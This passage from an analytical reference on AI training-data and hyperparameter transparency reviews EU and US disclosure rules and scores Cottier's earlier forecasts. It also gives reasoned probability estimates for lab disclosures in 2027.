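Even a perfect summary would leave out how developers turned the sources into a model. *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) argues that laws about the contents of datasets fail to reveal the practices, standards and reasons behind the datasets. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu et al., 2026) compares such laws to nutrition labels and argues that policymakers have paid too little attention to research on which disclosures work.

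European regulators are entitled to much more information than the public. The AI Act requires providers to keep technical documentation and give it to the Commission's AI Office on request, though open-source models are exempt unless they are powerful enough to count as a systemic risk. The documentation must cover the model's architecture, parameter count, training compute, training time and the main design choices in training. So OpenAI must be ready to give officials the kind of information it has withheld from the public since GPT-4. The Act doesn't name learning rates, but they could well count as design choices.

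Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to enforce these duties. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’*, lists its powers to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrections. The Commission can ask for source code when it runs an evaluation. Officials must keep trade secrets confidential, so these powers wouldn't help a university reproduce a model or an author find out whether a lab had copied a book. Martino Lena points out that even the regulator may miss some important decisions, such as when a lab chose to stop testing, because the law doesn't require providers to disclose them as decisions.

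The Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* found the same tendency more widely, with voluntary commitments and recent laws "increasingly focused on disclosing information behind closed doors". The report reviewed what 13 organisations had published about the effects of their models after release, so it doesn't measure disclosure about training. But the AI Act treats training details the same way, with a short summary for the public and a longer file for officials.

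The main federal bills in the United States would probably increase private disclosure to the government. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three proposals, none of which had become law by 4 December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. One would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they might see training code and hyperparameters. As Transformer describes them, the bills aim to control dangerous models, and their main provisions don't require labs to publish training recipes. None would override stronger state laws, so AB 2013 would probably remain in force if xAI loses its case.

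## Making the forecast

Labs already withhold the training data and code for so many models that the practice can't become much more common. A useful forecast therefore has to concentrate on hyperparameters and on the labs that release their weights. Checking an old forecast helps show how much confidence a new one deserves. In December 2022, Cottier's study of GPT-3-like models gave probabilities for what the leading developers would publish in later years, and four of those years have passed.

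### How Cottier's forecasts turned out

The usual measure of a forecast is the Brier score, $(p - o)^2$, where $p$ is the probability someone gave and $o$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

| Forecast | Probability | Position in December 2026 | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The top three developers will be more closed than in 2022, in every year until transformative AI arrives | 70% | True so far | 0.09 if it holds |
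| Google will release fewer of its best language models | 65% | True on one reading | 0.12 |
| Some developer that wants to spread its models will stay within a year of the best ones until the end of 2027 | 70% | True so far | 0.09 if it holds |
| Less wealthy groups will stay frustrated enough to create demand for open models until the end of 2027 | 80% | Probably true, but hard to test | 0.04 if it holds |

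The first forecast compares each year with 2022 rather than the previous year, so the small gains that OpenAI and Google made in Stanford's 2024 index don't count against it. In 2022, Google and DeepMind still published the hyperparameters of their largest language models. The two have since merged, and *The State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026) describes the frontier as a race between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. None of the three is known to have published a flagship model's hyperparameters since GPT-4.

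Strictly, nobody can score this forecast yet, because it runs until transformative AI arrives and people will argue about when that is. A single year in which labs became more open would make it false and raise the score to 0.49. But Cottier would presumably have given more than 70% to a forecast covering only four years, so 0.09 slightly understates how well it has gone. The score also depends on counting only flagship models. An average over every model would include Google's Gemma and OpenAI's GPT-OSS, which have open weights.

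The Google forecast was about weights. Google had released two of the six language models that Cottier listed from 2019 to 2022, and it has since kept its main Gemini models private, so it now releases fewer of its best models. But if "today" in the forecast meant only 2022, Google had just withheld its two newest models, so the number it released was already zero and couldn't fall. A strict judge might then call the forecast false, which would give it a score of 0.42.

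Cottier also expected open releases made in reaction to closed ones to continue for at least five years. Cottier gave no single probability for this, but the last two rows of the table are the reasons for it, and multiplying their probabilities gives 56%. The forecast looks likely to come true, although part of the reasoning was wrong. Cottier thought the leaders would stay more than two years ahead of others, which would keep outsiders frustrated, but by most measurements in 2026 the best open-weight models are less than a year behind.

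The two forecasts that can be roughly scored average 0.11, which is good but proves little. Both follow from the belief that commercial reasons for secrecy would outweigh the reasons for openness, and Google's decisions count towards both, so they are closer to one success than two. Someone who knew nothing about AI and guessed that labs would become more secretive had perhaps an even chance of doing as well.

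Larger sets of forecasts have the same problem. Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, analysed an AI tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus. It found no overall bias when it pooled the questions, but the result changed when it separated them by subject. One would expect this if forecasters' errors on the same subject tend to be correlated.

### How much further the code count can rise

In the AI Index, 80 of 95 notable models from 2025, or 84%, came without training code. Suppose that the underlying rate never changed and that each model were an independent draw from it. The yearly figure would still move by luck, and 19 times out of 20 the change between two years would be smaller than

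$$1.96 \sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.842 \times 0.158}{95}} \approx 0.10$$

or about 10 percentage points. To stand out from chance, the next count would have to reach about 90 models out of 95. Only 15 models in the 2025 count were not already listed as lacking code, so withholding would have to take over two-thirds of the remaining room in a single year. The rise from 82% to 84% in 2025 was far too small to mean anything by this test, whereas the 18-point jump in 2024 passed it.

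The real threshold is probably higher, because models from the same lab aren't independent. Stanford HAI counts 19 notable models from OpenAI in 2025, 12 from Google, 11 from Alibaba, 7 from Anthropic and 5 from xAI. If every lab treated all its models alike, the 95 models would carry about as much information as 11 independent ones. The threshold would then be about 30 points, nearly twice the room that is left. (This is an extreme case. Most of the same labs also appear in consecutive years, which makes the figure steadier.)

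So the code count can barely show any further spread of withholding, but it could still show a reversal. A fall to 70% would be hard to explain by chance if models were even roughly independent.

### Where withholding can still spread

Open-weight labs have more left to withhold. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) checked 41 releases against 24 pre-training questions from Stanford's 2025 index. They classed 27 as open-weight and 14 as open source, and compared each model with its predecessor in the same family where they could.

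In 24 such comparisons, labs disclosed less about the newer model 11 times, more 6 times and the same amount 7 times. DeepSeek's score fell from 6 to 3 over its last three releases in the study. Meta's fell from 10 for the first Llama to 6 for Llama 2, then rose to 8 for Llama 3.1. The score for Microsoft's Phi models rose from 5 to 9, then fell to 3.

That suggests a drift towards secrecy, but only weakly. If each of the 17 changes had been equally likely to go up or down, at least 11 would have gone down about 17% of the time. The method may also exaggerate the decline a little, because Islam and Zaman scored the documents available in 2026, and developers had had longer to add documentation for older models. They used an AI model to draft the scores, then both checked every one.

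None of the 27 open-weight releases came with training code or enough information to rebuild the dataset, so the share withholding these items can't rise. But 23 of the 27 stated the amount of data, and developers could stop doing so. Descriptions of the data could also get worse or better. The German benchmark *MÖVE* found that 7 of 39 models came with full documentation of how their developers selected and cleaned it, while about half had no information on measures against unsuitable training data.

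None of the 24 questions covers the learning rate, so they can miss settings that a lab still publishes. *Towards joint scaling laws with optimal batch size schedules* (2026) lists DeepSeek-V4 among the models with a published schedule for learning rate and batch size. DeepSeek kept publishing these settings while it disclosed less about other parts of pre-training.

Other developers still use such settings. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the report on a fully open family of models unrelated to Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, describes how the team chose a batch size. The team started from DeepSeek-V3's published figure of about 63 million tokens, because it planned to train on a similar amount of text, and aimed for 67 million. It also tested batches about half as large, and tried nine learning rates for each combination of model and batch size. The team still had to run this search despite having DeepSeek's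 figure, which fits the fairly modest savings Cottier estimated.

### Five questions for 2027

The questions below cover each item for the labs where it matters most. The probabilities are this reference's own estimates, made in December 2026.

| Question | What counts | Starting evidence | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will OpenAI, Anthropic or Google publish its flagship's parameter count and learning rate by 31 December 2027? | Both numbers, in the lab's own document, for its most capable public model at the time | No known case since GPT-4 | 2% |
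| Will at least two of the five leading open-weight developers publish their learning rate and batch size by 31 December 2027? | Pre-training settings for each developer's best open-weight model on Artificial Analysis's index on 1 December 2027 | Two of four prominent releases in 2025 | 55% |
| Will any of the five leading open-weight developers publish its full training code by 31 December 2027? | Code that runs the whole of pre-training, for the same models as in the row above | None of 27 open-weight releases | 7% |
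| Will any of the 13 companies in Stanford's 2025 index offer its flagship's full training data on 31 December 2027? | The data itself, for every stage of training, which anyone can download | At most one of 13 in 2025, on a generous reading | 3% |
| Will at least two organisations release a fully open model with 7 billion or more weights during 2027? | Weights, training data, training code and hyperparameters, which anyone can download | Ai2 and the Swiss Apertus project in 2025 | 85% |

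The 2% forecast for the three leading labs is much lower than the estimate from Laplace's rule of succession, which after four years without an event puts the chance for the next year at $(0+1)/(4+2)$, or 17%. The rule assumes we know nothing about the cause, but we know that these labs have strong commercial reasons to stay quiet and that the European documentation covering model size goes to officials in confidence. The public campaign for disclosure is also mostly about other numbers. Bachler (2026), in *AI leaders say they want transparency*, asks companies to publish their training compute, which a lab could do without disclosing its learning rate.

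"None of 27" is weaker evidence about training code than it sounds, because Islam and Zaman put models whose code was substantially accessible in the other group. A yes would most likely come from Nvidia entering the top five, since it already publishes much of its training software to help sell chips. It could also come from DeepSeek publishing the rest of its training system.

The estimate for releasing training data is lower than the one for code because of copyright. A company needs the right to redistribute everything in a dataset before releasing it, and few large datasets meet that condition. IBM is the most likely of the 13 companies to release its data, but it would have to make public what it now shows to auditors.

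Fully open models have a good chance of continuing because their developers don't depend on selling access. Newcomers also keep appearing. *K2-Horizon* describes one, and *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes another, which was released with its weights, data, recipe and a record of the entire pre-training computation. Its developers supply software that lets a user rerun a single training step and confirm that the result matches theirs exactly, so many volunteers can together check the whole run. Judging by its name, the model is too small to meet the 7-billion-parameter minimum, which is there so that a student project can't settle the question.

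### One estimate step by step

The 55% forecast for open-weight hyperparameters starts from a base rate of 50%, drawn from a very small sample: two of the four prominent releases of 2025 had a published learning rate and batch size.

The next step is to allow for change. In Islam and Zaman's 24 comparisons, the older models had together met 173 requirements. The newer ones lost 38 of these, or 22%, and gained 28 of the 403 that the older ones had missed, or 7%. If learning rates behave like the average item in that study, the share of labs publishing them changes with each generation of models as

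$$p_{\text{next}} = 0.78\,p + 0.07\,(1 - p)$$

Starting from 50%, this gives about 43% after one generation and 37% after two, which is roughly the number of flagships a lab might release between mid-2025 and the end of 2027. (If the same rates continued for many generations, the share would settle at about 24%.)

With a 37% chance for each of five developers, and no connection between them, the chance that at least two publish is

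$$1 - 0.63^5 - 5 \times 0.37 \times 0.63^4 \approx 0.61$$

The remaining adjustments are matters of judgement. Labs give up less by publishing hyperparameters than by publishing data, and DeepSeek has kept publishing its hyperparameters. Both are reasons to raise the estimate. But the top five may include American newcomers such as Amazon, which want customers for their hosting and gain little from publishing hyperparameters. Labs also watch one another and face the same market, so several could stop at once. No law in force or close to passing would require any of them to publish a learning rate. Together, these adjustments lower the forecast from 61% to 55%.

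The result depends heavily on the share assumed for each developer. A share of 50% would give 81%, and a share of 24% would give 35%. Reading the technical reports of the current top five would improve this estimate more than refining the arithmetic.

If all five questions resolve in the more likely direction, the average Brier score will be about 0.05, less than half of Cottier's. That would not show greater skill, because four of the outcomes are close to certain and only the question about open-weight hyperparameters is a real test of forecasting.

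### How such questions go wrong

People have been forecasting the details of closed models for years, and many of their questions had no usable answer. In Metaculus' *How many parameters will GPT-4 have (if it is released)* (2020), 110 forecasters settled on a median of 3.6 trillion. OpenAI never published the number, and Metaculus resolved the question as ambiguous. RyanBeck (2022) set a later deadline in *If GPT-4 is announced before 2025, how many parameters will it have*. The 70 forecasters settled on about 1.8 trillion, and that question also resolved as ambiguous, in January 2025.

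Both questions would have had clear answers if they had asked whether OpenAI would publish the number. Forecasters assumed it would and spent their effort estimating the size, but they could have checked only whether OpenAI disclosed it.

The play-money betting site Manifold has similar questions. Traders on *Will GPT-5 have over 1 trillion parameters?* put the chance at 93%, and the market stays open until 2030. In *Will GPT-5 have fewer parameters than GPT-4?*, one trader based an argument on GPT-4's rumoured size as if it were an established fact. *Which LLM has more parameters?*, which compares GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, will resolve once the answer becomes "generally well-known and accepted", so a rumour repeated often enough could settle it.

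Questions about open weights are much easier to settle, because anyone can count the weights. Manifold's *Weights in largest open-weight AI model before July 2026?* (2025) resolved yes for its lowest threshold, 1 trillion. Its creator still had to limit the question to models that are "pretty good", because someone could otherwise have posted an enormous file of random numbers.

An outside estimate can also settle a question without any disclosure from a lab. A Manifold market on whether a training run will cost more than $1 billion by the end of 2026 accepts a figure from the lab, an outside calculation or an academic estimate. A yes might mean that a lab had become more open or only that an outsider had estimated the cost. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025), on runs of at least $10^{27}$ operations, notes that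 labs often keep the exact figures to themselves and cites Epoch AI's estimates. Using estimates is reasonable for a question about compute, but it means the question can't measure openness.

Definitions can also become unusable over time. RyanBeck, will_aldred and NMorrison (2023) asked the same question about January 1 of several years in *Will there be a frontier open-source AI model*. The answer was no for 2024 and yes for 2025, and the 2026 question was void. People dispute what "frontier" and "open-source" mean, so the table above names an index, a date and the items a lab must publish. For cases the rules don't cover, the *Long list of AI questions* suggests a "resolution council", a group of people who agree to judge the outcome.

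Another mistake is to count executives' statements about transparency as evidence that their labs will disclose more. In September 2026 Sam Altman said OpenAI wanted "to really overcommunicate and be extremely transparent", and Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote that "the public deserves to know what is going on". Bachler points out that both companies already have their compute figures and could publish them at any time. Ritchie found that neither had done so for a leading model by early December. Even a specific promise is weaker evidence than a release. Mozilla's September ranking of models uses a separate label for weights that a developer has promised but not released.

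Any fixed list of leading labs can go out of date as new labs enter. Cottier's top three in 2022 were Google, DeepMind and OpenAI, but a merger and the rise of Anthropic soon made that list obsolete. A related forecast on the Metaculus page for a question by dschwarz, PeterWildeford and will_aldred (2023) was that, before 2030, two new labs would become leaders within two years of their founding.

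The question about training data uses a fixed list of labs, so it tracks whether those labs changed their behaviour. The questions about open-weight developers cover whichever labs are in the top five on the day the questions resolve, so a newcomer could change the answers even if no lab changed its behaviour.

### What should change the estimates

The clearest signal would be a leading lab publishing the parameter count of a current flagship model. That should raise the forecast from 2% to perhaps 15%, since the lab would have disclosed half of what the question requires. Publishing the size of a retired model should hardly change the forecast. A law that made labs publish their training compute, as Bachler wants, would give them less reason to hide model size but wouldn't weaken their reasons for hiding the learning rate.

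The forecast for open-weight developers depends most on DeepSeek's next flagship model. If its report omits the learning rate, the 55% estimate should fall to about 40%, because DeepSeek is the most consistent publisher of the group. If hosting companies refuse to pay licence fees, some Chinese labs may stop releasing their best weights, and other developers would take their places in the top five. Government action could have the same effect, though Mozilla reports that the US government debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

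A final ruling by a higher court that training on lawfully acquired text is fair use would make it somewhat less risky to name sources. It might at most double the 3% estimate for full training data, because the ruling wouldn't allow labs to give away copies of the books they train on. If California wins its case against xAI, or the European Commission decides to reject answers such as ".com", public descriptions of data should improve, but the five estimates should change little.

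If the US National Science Foundation or Nvidia withdrew its support from Ai2, the 85% forecast for fully open models should drop to about 70%, since at least two other projects would have to release such models in the same year. New safety frameworks and agreements with outside evaluators should not change any of the five estimates unless they include a promise to publish training details by a set date.
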